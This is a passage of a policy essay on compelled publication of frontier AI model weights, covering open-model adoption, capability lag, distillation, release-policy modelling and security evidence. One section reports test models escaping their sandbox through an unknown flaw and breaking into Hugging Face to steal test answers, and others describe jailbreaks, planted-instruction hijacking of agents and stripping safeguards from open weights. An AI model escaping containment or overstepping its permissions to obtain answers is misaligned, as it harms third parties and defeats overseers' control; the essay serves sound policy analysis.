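An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design. But they did not have to manufacture anything, so the experiment tested only part of what a weapons programme must do. Even MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

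Dennis seems about right in concluding that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but does not stop a determined state. Documents alone therefore spread a technology less than people tend to fear. Among the materials a release order could cover, this applies best to training recipes and research notes.

The need for tacit knowledge applies much less to model weights than to nuclear technology. Dennis explains that tacit knowledge can be built into a machine. When biologists first learned to copy DNA in the laboratory, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the method work. Companies later built the method into equipment that anyone can learn to use. Weights go even further, because they already contain the results of the developer's skill in training the model.

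### Material, factories and computers

The Smyth Report did limited harm partly because its readers still had to obtain bomb material, which requires uranium, expensive plants and years of work. These requirements also give other countries a chance to notice a weapons programme. Under IAEA safeguards, inspectors count nuclear material, place seals and cameras in plants, and visit to check a government's records of its material. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail.

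| | Smyth Report | Civilian reactor | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | An account of which methods worked | A working machine, often with fuel and training | A working model |
| What misuse still requires | Bomb material, factories and skilled staff | A way to extract bomb material, and a weapon design | Computers, and whatever the particular crime requires |
| Supplier's influence afterwards | None | Fuel, parts and inspections | None |
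| Chance that outsiders notice misuse early | Fairly good | Fairly good | Poor |

Physical obstacles have not always worked as well as governments hoped. Groves told Congress in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. He knew about the uranium monopoly and had a low opinion of Soviet industry, but did not expect Stalin to sacrifice so much of the civilian economy to the project. Uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once governments looked for it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's programme because they did not expect it to use a 1940s method that the Americans had long ago abandoned.

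Training a frontier model is the stage of AI development most like making bomb material. It takes a very large number of advanced chips, which use a lot of electricity and fill buildings that outsiders can see. A government that published its developers' training methods could still slow other countries by restricting their supply of chips, as Groves did with uranium. The restriction would probably weaken over time, as his did, because other countries would have a strong reason to make their own chips.

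Running a finished model is much easier to hide. A criminal group could rent the eight to fifteen chips needed to run Kimi K3, or put them in an ordinary office. An inspector who found the chips could not tell from the outside whether they were being used to write advertisements or attack a bank. A company that rents out chips might notice something suspicious, but it usually knows less about what its customers are doing than a provider that runs the model for them.

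Computing power limits how much one group can do at once. If eight chips could run 50 agents (an invented figure), running 10,000 agents would take 1,600 chips, which would be expensive and attract more attention. But the number of chips needed for a given capability falls as developers find more efficient methods, whereas a nuclear bomb always needs a minimum amount of fissile material.

Some kinds of misuse also require physical resources. Making a biological weapon takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, although a capable model could help with the skill by explaining why an experiment failed. Breaking into computers requires little more than other computers. A government drafting a release order could test models for both kinds of danger and exempt those whose most dangerous abilities can be used without scarce resources. The exemption would have to be strict, because after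 releasing weights by mistake, a government could not limit their use by withholding fuel or spare parts, as it can with a nuclear reactor.

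## What voluntary open-weight releases have shown

AI developers have voluntarily published the weights of hundreds of models, and these releases show how far weights spread once anyone can download them. The effect of publication on the frontier is harder to see, because developers choose which models to publish and usually keep their best ones private.

The best-known recent releases include DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, published that August. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and in late July Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3. Alibaba has published more than 460 models in its Qwen family, according to Fortune (2026).

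### Downloads, derivatives and use

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Their total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of these, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama models.

A download here means any request for a model's files. A company that copies a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one download, while an automated software test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 a year. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, many of which can run on a good laptop. These models are much smaller than the frontier models a release order would cover.

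Hugging Face's own count, published in August, is higher than Lambert and Brand's. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026 alone, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. Growth since March explains some of the difference, and Lambert and Brand's exclusion of several kinds of model, such as image generators, may explain more. Neither count includes ModelScope, a Chinese website that also distributes models.

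Another measure is the number of derivatives, which are models that people make by adapting a published one. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with about 200 more appearing every day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. For Llama, the August figures imply about 32,000, although AI Frontiers had put the number at 140,000 a year earlier. The number can't have fallen that much, so the sources must be using different definitions of a derivative. Each derivative also counts equally, whether it is a hobbyist's experiment or a hospital's diagnostic tool.

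Download and derivative counts don't show how much people use a model. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, counts tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cautions that such figures can mislead, since most people who use Anthropic's Claude models probably don't go through OpenRouter.

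| Measure | Date | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| All Hugging Face downloads | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% |
| Total downloads of the language models that Lambert and Brand tracked | To March 2026 | 56% |
| New derivatives on Hugging Face | February 2026 | 70% |
| OpenRouter tokens, leading open models only | January 2026 | 73% |
| OpenRouter tokens, all models | April 2026 | Over 45% |

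The Chinese share is the part of the demand for weights that suppliers outside American law already meet. A newly published American model would often replace a Chinese one instead of reaching people who had no open model.

Lambert and Brand found that downloads of the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss ran at roughly 17 to 20 times their target for a model of that size. But *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which examined the models researchers use in their papers, found gpt-oss in only 0.7% of papers. Qwen appeared in 62% of the 2026 papers that used several families of models, though researchers who compare many models may include one without relying on it. Researchers already had good open models when gpt-oss arrived, and many seem to have had little reason to switch.

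### How hosting lowers prices

Competition among hosts pushes the price of a published model towards the cost of running it. Suppose, with invented figures, that serving a million tokens costs $0.80 and the developer charges $3. One host can take customers from the developer by charging $2, and another can undercut that host at $1.50. The price falls until it is just above $0.80, because the other hosts don't have to recover the cost of training. A host that finds a more efficient way to run the model can charge even less.

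Open models can also benefit customers who stay with a closed model, because those customers can threaten to switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open models lower prices mainly through this threat rather than through actual switching. DeepSeek-V3, for example, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price.

The savings from using open models vary greatly with the comparison. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compares costs on security tasks that both models in a pair always solved. The open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. But the investor Tunguz (2026) found that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper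 per token than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Better chips and software have also lowered prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier. Its examples of cheap models include Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is closed. Prices of flagship models have not followed the same steady decline, partly because developers charge a large premium for models that reason at length.

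This pattern suggests that a release order would lower prices more than voluntary releases have. It would bring competing hosts into the flagship market, where developers' markups are still highest. Customers would benefit, but developers would also lose more than they have from voluntary releases.

### Who can run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 needs at least eight data-centre chips. If each rents for $4 an hour (an invented price), the eight cost about $23,000 a month, even if nobody uses the model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for access to K3 on its own service. At that price, $23,000 buys nearly 7.7 billion tokens.

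The village school from the earlier example would use far fewer. If each of its 200 pupils used 20,000 tokens on each of 20 school days a month, the school would need 80 million tokens a month, costing $240. Using a hosted K3 would therefore cost the school about a hundredth of what running it on its own chips would. A large bank might use enough tokens to justify its own chips, or pay for them anyway to keep its customers' data private.

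McGuire points out that K3, even when hosted, costs more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models. Other hosts can undercut Moonshot, but they all need a lot of expensive chips, which limits how far the price can fall.

Dependence on hosts also gives governments some power over a model whose weights are already public. McGuire wants the US government to ban American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models and to ban anyone from running them on American chips. The school would then probably lose access to K3, but a criminal group with its own chips and copy of the weights could ignore the ban. Lambert (2026) objects in *6 months to live for open models* that such bans would mostly stop people who obey them.

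Smaller models reduce the need for hosts, but only after a delay. According to an August 2025 analysis summarized in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that can run on consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year. The school could eventually run something like today's K3 on its own computers, but by then K3 would be well behind the frontier.

### How far open models lag

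To measure the lag, researchers take a new open model, find the earliest closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases. AISI did this with 70 short security tasks, giving each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also ran a longer test, a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has few simulations of that kind.

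General measures of capability show a similar or slightly shorter lag. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Test | Published | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 |
| General capability (Edwards and Emberson) | May 2026 | 4 |
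| Security tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Security index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The general lag grew by about a month between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI found that the lag on security tasks had shrunk. Epoch AI's security estimate from October is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it is based on a newer open model, GLM-5.3, and different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

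The method also measures only how long ago a closed model reached the same score. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis when it came out, matching GPT-5.4, which had been released 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60, and the 3.4-month gap doesn't show how soon an open model will reach that score. If closed models have just made an unusually large advance, open ones may need longer to match it.

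Test scores may also overstate the abilities of open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. AISI notes a smaller error that makes open models look worse, since it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

A law like Gold's would give the public the weights of a frontier model perhaps four to seven months before people could otherwise download a comparable one. That lead would be longer for skills that the tests miss.

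### Distillation

Open models can gain some of the abilities of closed models through distillation, even if the closed models' weights are not released. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, use the stronger model to filter errors out of training data, or have it grade the weaker model's attempts at problems that are hard to mark automatically.

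In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its models. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that these exchanges produced 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, so the three companies would have had plenty of material.

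Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. McGuire says that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. According to the blogger ignacyr, Kratsios gave no public proof, and Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 were too few to train such a model. Fable was also offline for part of that time. The timing doesn't rule out distillation, though, because a developer can add distilled answers late in training, and Moonshot could have collected answers from earlier Claude models.

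The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak results in security tests fit the accusation that it was distilled from Claude. Anthropic blocks many requests about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking. This is plausible, but a company with few chips might also have concentrated on skills that sell better. CNAS warns that distillation and a developer's own priorities can produce the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

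Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves. CNAS explains that measuring this directly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at frontier scale. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several times over, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the richest laboratories' advantage in computing power.

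Converting that saving into months takes further assumptions. Suppose distillation cuts the computing power needed for a given model by three quarters, and better methods halve the requirement every eight months. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could then train the model 16 months sooner than without distillation. If its supply of computing power was also doubling every eight months, distillation would save it only eight months.

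Distillation also copies some skills better than others. Epoch AI compared R1 with smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 84% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. McGuire says distillation replaces only part of the training process.

Lambert calls the campaign against distillation regulatory capture, because Anthropic would gain commercially from a ban on the Chinese models it complains about. He also argues that a company with a truly dangerous model shouldn't offer hosted access to it. That argument has some force, but the alleged distillation could still have happened.

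Distillation already moves some capability from closed models to open ones, so a release order would add less to rivals' knowledge than it otherwise would. It would still help them, because anyone running a released model on their own chips could read all of the step-by-step reasoning it produces before answering. Many American developers hide this reasoning to make distillation harder.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's dissent

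K3 came close to the best American models on many tests, and some US officials considered restricting Chinese models. Companies that wanted to protect open weights responded on 24 July with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that 77 organisations signed it, and a later version lists more than 200.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights spread AI to more businesses, reduce costs and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, pay for shared training data and tools, and avoid premature restrictions, but they do not ask it to make anyone publish models. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

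Many of the signatories would profit when other companies publish their models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, while CoreWeave and Together AI rent out computing power or host models. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they still rely on selling access to closed models.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen some kinds of competition. But he disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation.

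Both sides were arguing about whether developers should remain free to publish. A company can support that freedom and still oppose a release order, as Google and OpenAI presumably would, because an order would take the choice away.

### Models that developers chose to release

According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was behind the frontier. Two days later, OpenAI released the closed GPT-5, which scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 140.8 for the larger gpt-oss model. Even Alibaba, which publishes more widely used models than anyone else, offers some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service.

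Developers also change their minds about publishing weights. Baidu began publishing them after the success of R1, while Meta moved towards closed models and then said that it would eventually publish versions of its new ones. The available evidence therefore comes from models whose developers expected publication to help them, or at least not to hurt them much. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, for example, doesn't show that publishing GPT-5 would have done the company as little harm.

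The same selection probably makes open weights look less popular than a compelled release would be. Many customers pay for closed models because they want the best one, and hosts would be keen to sell it for less. But the figures for small models could overstate the popularity of a compelled release, since few people who download a model for their laptop could run a frontier model themselves.

Spending on frontier AI has continued despite open releases. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, and Epoch AI describes a boom in data-centre construction larger than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. McGuire fears that American companies won't be able to justify their investments if Chinese companies can copy the results for free. Investors have not so far acted as if they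 share that fear, though nobody knows how much they would have spent without open competitors.

Investors may lose confidence if developers are ordered to release their models. Closed developers have kept a lead of some months that customers have been willing to pay for, and same-day publication would remove it. Investors have also had only a few months to react to serious competition from open models. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

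According to Interconnects, the Chinese labs that publish their models will probably run short of money before the closed American labs do. If that happens, open models would probably fall further behind closed ones, and a release order would then widen access more than it would today.

There is little sign yet that published weights have helped anyone overtake the leading developers. DeepSeek's new training methods may have sped up richer laboratories that could copy them, but DeepSeek described those methods in papers, which an order covering only weights would not require. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important advances, including the first reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power. Open models have never held a clear lead, according to Tunguz, so there is no example of what other developers would do with the weights of the world's best model.

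## Whether release helps attackers or defenders more

Anyone can download published weights, including criminals and foreign intelligence agencies, so a release order would help some people who attack computer systems as well as those who defend them. Who gains more depends partly on what each could get without the order. If a spy agency would have stolen an equally good model within a month, the order speeds up its access by a month at most. A hospital that would otherwise have waited two years for such a model gets it two years sooner.

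In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey models this idea mathematically to compare several ways of releasing an AI system that could help both attackers and defenders.

### Who already has a substitute

Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get around a developer's decision to withhold its model by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through a middleman or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and easy to get, so their numbers grow when access becomes easier. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software and protect their own systems.

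Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. A rate of 0.95 means an average wait of 1/0.95 years, or about a year and three weeks. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). To see why, suppose the t years are split into n short periods. The chance of finding no substitute in one period is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of finding none in all n periods is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the periods get shorter.

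Immediate release gives the group the capability for certain. Without release, the group would have had it by year t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). If the capability has usefulness q to the group, release adds

q[1 − (1 − e^(−λt))] = qe^(−λt).

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1) and opportunistic attackers have no substitutes, the formula gives these gains.

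| Years after release | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do, because defenders are slower to find substitutes when a model is withheld. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, so release could still do more harm than good if there are many of them.

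The rates are illustrative, and other values can reverse the result. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, adversaries would gain 3.7 times as much from release as defenders after one year. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In the main comparison of policies, Commey assumes that it is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, defenders still gain more after a year (0.47 versus 0.43), but adversaries gain more for roughly the first seven months.

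Open models match closed ones on security tasks after four to seven months. Commey assumes that the groups find their substitutes independently, but a new open model becomes available to all of them on the same day, including the opportunistic attackers. A release order may therefore have most of its effect on security, good or bad, before the next comparable open model appears.

### Four release policies

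Commey uses the model to compare four policies. The developer can keep control of access, or give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later. It can also publish immediately, either with safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or with minimal restrictions. Each policy's value to society is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt)[b(t) − H(t)] dt − I,

where the integral runs over all future time. Here b is the benefit from wider access, including privacy and competition, and H is the expected harm. I is a one-off loss, such as the cost of being unable to recall published weights, and ρ is a discount rate that gives later years less weight. Harm depends on how far the adversaries' capability exceeds the defenders', and a large gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Opportunistic misuse adds to it.

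Commey then varied thirteen inputs to create 2,048 settings and recorded the best policy in each. The table also includes results for a second set of 2,048 settings with wider ranges.

| Policy | Value at baseline | Best policy, main ranges (% of settings) | Best policy, wider ranges (% of settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, then release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3 | 23.7 |
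| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6 | 33.4 |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3 | 32.3 |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

The percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each setting is. They also depend heavily on the ranges chosen. With a narrower set of ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7% of settings, less than a quarter of its share with the wider ones. Within the main ranges, its share rises from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse is lowest to 38.2% where it is highest, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness increase. Someone who already believes that openness is valuable and misuse is rare can therefore get a result that favors release, and someone who believes the opposite can get one that favors control.

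A law like Gold's would require immediate release. With the main ranges, one of the two kinds of immediate release is best in about half of the settings, and some form of publication, immediate or delayed, is best in four-fifths. The higher share is weaker support for an order that allows a delay than it appears, because the best delay at the baseline is 1.72 years, and by then an open rival would probably have made the order pointless. That delay is also close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation.

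Commey's comparison also starts with a model that a laboratory has already built, so it leaves out the possibility that a release order would discourage investment in the next one. If the order delayed a dangerous model by a year, everyone would have an extra year to prepare for it, but defenders would also wait a year longer to use it.

### A head start for selected defenders

Early access gives defenders a real head start only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the public release comes after τ years. The probability of success is

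[μ/(μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defender would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody finishes before the public release. At Commey's baseline, defenders take an average of 4.8 months. The table compares these defenders with slower ones who take two years, with the adversaries' rate held at its baseline of 0.95.

| Length of head start | Chance of success if defenders average 4.8 months | Chance of success if defenders average 2 years |
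|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 10% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% |
| 12 months | 70% | 26% |
| No public release | 72% | 34% |

Extra time can't make up for slow defenders, because the adversaries keep looking for substitutes in the meantime.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

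Fixing the flaws has been much slower. In May, Techzine reported that only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed by then had patches. A patch took about two weeks on average, and some volunteers who maintain free software had asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by November, many of them not public or not yet confirmed. Anthropic's public records marked 217 of the findings as fixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), those records contained 5,276 real and distinct flaws, so the 217 marked as fixed were about 4% of the total.

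At Commey's baseline rate, about 77% of defenders would have finished within seven months. The comparison is rough because many of the flaws were recent discoveries and the public records miss repairs that companies make privately. Techzine reported that business customers of another Anthropic security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, presumably in their own software. VulnCheck also sells security information, so it may have a commercial reason to criticise a rival source. Even so, judging by the 4% figure, the slow column of the table seems closer to the truth for free software, which much other software depends on.

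More access to the model would not necessarily speed up the repairs, because people still have to check each report. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. An attacker has an easier job, since one working flaw may be enough. If a developer had to publish a model like Mythos now, attackers could use it to look for the thousands of flaws that nobody has fixed.

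The software industry has long given defenders a similar head start on individual flaws. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available. This works because the patch makes the published information mostly harmless. But a published model can go on finding new flaws, so defenders would have to keep finding them first.

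Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details of its results. If other models are equally good and adversaries can use them, withholding Mythos delays the adversaries very little and gives the defenders given access hardly any head start.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

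In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into some internal systems at the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The agents then stole login credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. They got into some internal datasets, but the company found no evidence that they altered the public models on its site.

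The company's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried hosted frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Using their own servers also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company.

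A few days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on a set of hacking problems. For the test, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off the separate programs that block dangerous activity in its products. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face's database to steal the answers.

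Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* also quotes Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, who said restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers still have capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, thought the developers should instead give different users different levels of access. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face was more cautious than Delangue and said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

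The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. It is much weaker evidence for ordering developers to release their models, because Hugging Face already had such a model in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published voluntarily a month earlier. Commey adds that nobody has compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same log, so its exact contribution is unknown.

The attack is a reason for caution because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while running with weakened safeguards, and anyone who had their weights could run them that way. A release order would have given that option to every criminal group with enough chips. But OpenAI had kept the prototype entirely private, and this did not prevent the attack.

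Developers could help defenders without publishing their models. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams more freedom to use its models. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic reorganised its security access into three tiers in October. Commey suggests giving identified responders either an emergency mode, with detailed logs and a later review, or a model they can run privately and test before they need it.

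These arrangements leave the developer to decide who counts as a defender. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge as saying that academics studying attacks find it much harder to get special access than those studying defence. A hosted model can also become unavailable in an emergency, as Fable 5 did in June. A hospital with its own copy of a model would not need the developer's approval and could keep using the model in an emergency.

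### Safeguards on published models

Commey's baseline assumes that the safeguards on a published model deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards. The 62% figure would be far too high for some downloadable models.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions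 planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away their users' passwords, so defenders who download a model with weak safeguards can be harmed by using it.

The announcement also promoted American AI and quoted the commerce secretary on the danger of relying on foreign models. Its figures don't show that openness itself was responsible for the results. The Manhattan Institute notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the study, and sees this as a reason to want more American releases. If businesses are going to use open models anyway, they would be safer with ones whose developers had worked harder on security.

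That argument is stronger for hijacking than for deliberate misuse, because businesses have good reason to keep the protections against hijacking, while criminals want to remove the refusals. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open models, but people who run the model themselves can still remove its safeguards. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how a researcher asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered.

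MacCarthy still wants developers to include safeguards, because people can sometimes defeat safeguards on closed models too. Another reason, from Commey's model, is that a refusal that stops only careless or unskilled people is still useful if there are many of them and it doesn't get in the way of defenders too often.

Publishing a model's weights would also leave out safeguards that run separately from them. Fable 5, for example, sends questions about cybersecurity to an older model, and OpenAI's products use separate programs to block dangerous activity. A release order could require developers to publish these safeguards too, but it could not make anyone use them.

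### Flaws discovered after publication

Developers often learn about a model's dangers only after many people have used it. If someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the provider can block the jailbreak for every user or withdraw the model while fixing the problem. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a safer version, which careful businesses will probably install, but attackers will keep the old one.

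Commey represents this loss by the one-off cost I, which is 0.38 for immediate release with safeguards and zero for controlled access. With the other baseline values unchanged, the cost would have to reach about 0.73 before controlled access became better than such a release. Nobody has measured this cost, and someone who thinks a published model could contribute to a pandemic would set it far above 0.73. The other values would then hardly affect the result.

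Controlled access can also cause losses that are hard to reverse. Thieves might steal the weights from the developer, or a government might take control of the system and use it against its critics. When Commey raises the harm assigned to such failures from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of settings in which controlled access is best falls from 25.8% to 12.7%.

MacCarthy thinks governments could still restrict a dangerous model after its publication by ordering Hugging Face to remove it and cloud companies to stop running it. These orders, like the ban on hosting Chinese models that McGuire wants, would probably deter some opportunistic attackers but not a foreign agency that had already copied the model. MacCarthy accepts that the United States would need other countries' cooperation, especially China's.

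Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. His first argument is persuasive when a comparable open model already exists. If none exists, forcing a developer to release its model would create one, and later restrictions would then be pointless.

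### One rule for models with different risks

Commey compares policies for one model at a time, whereas a release order would apply the same policy to many. The gap between the best open and closed models shows how much applying one policy to many models could matter. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the results with those of the best closed models.

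| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attacks completed in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | – | 0 | 20 on average |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated company had no active defenders, so the results exaggerate what the models could do to a well-protected one. But the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, as anyone with the weights could do. The last column is therefore a fair guide to the capabilities a release order would have made public that month.

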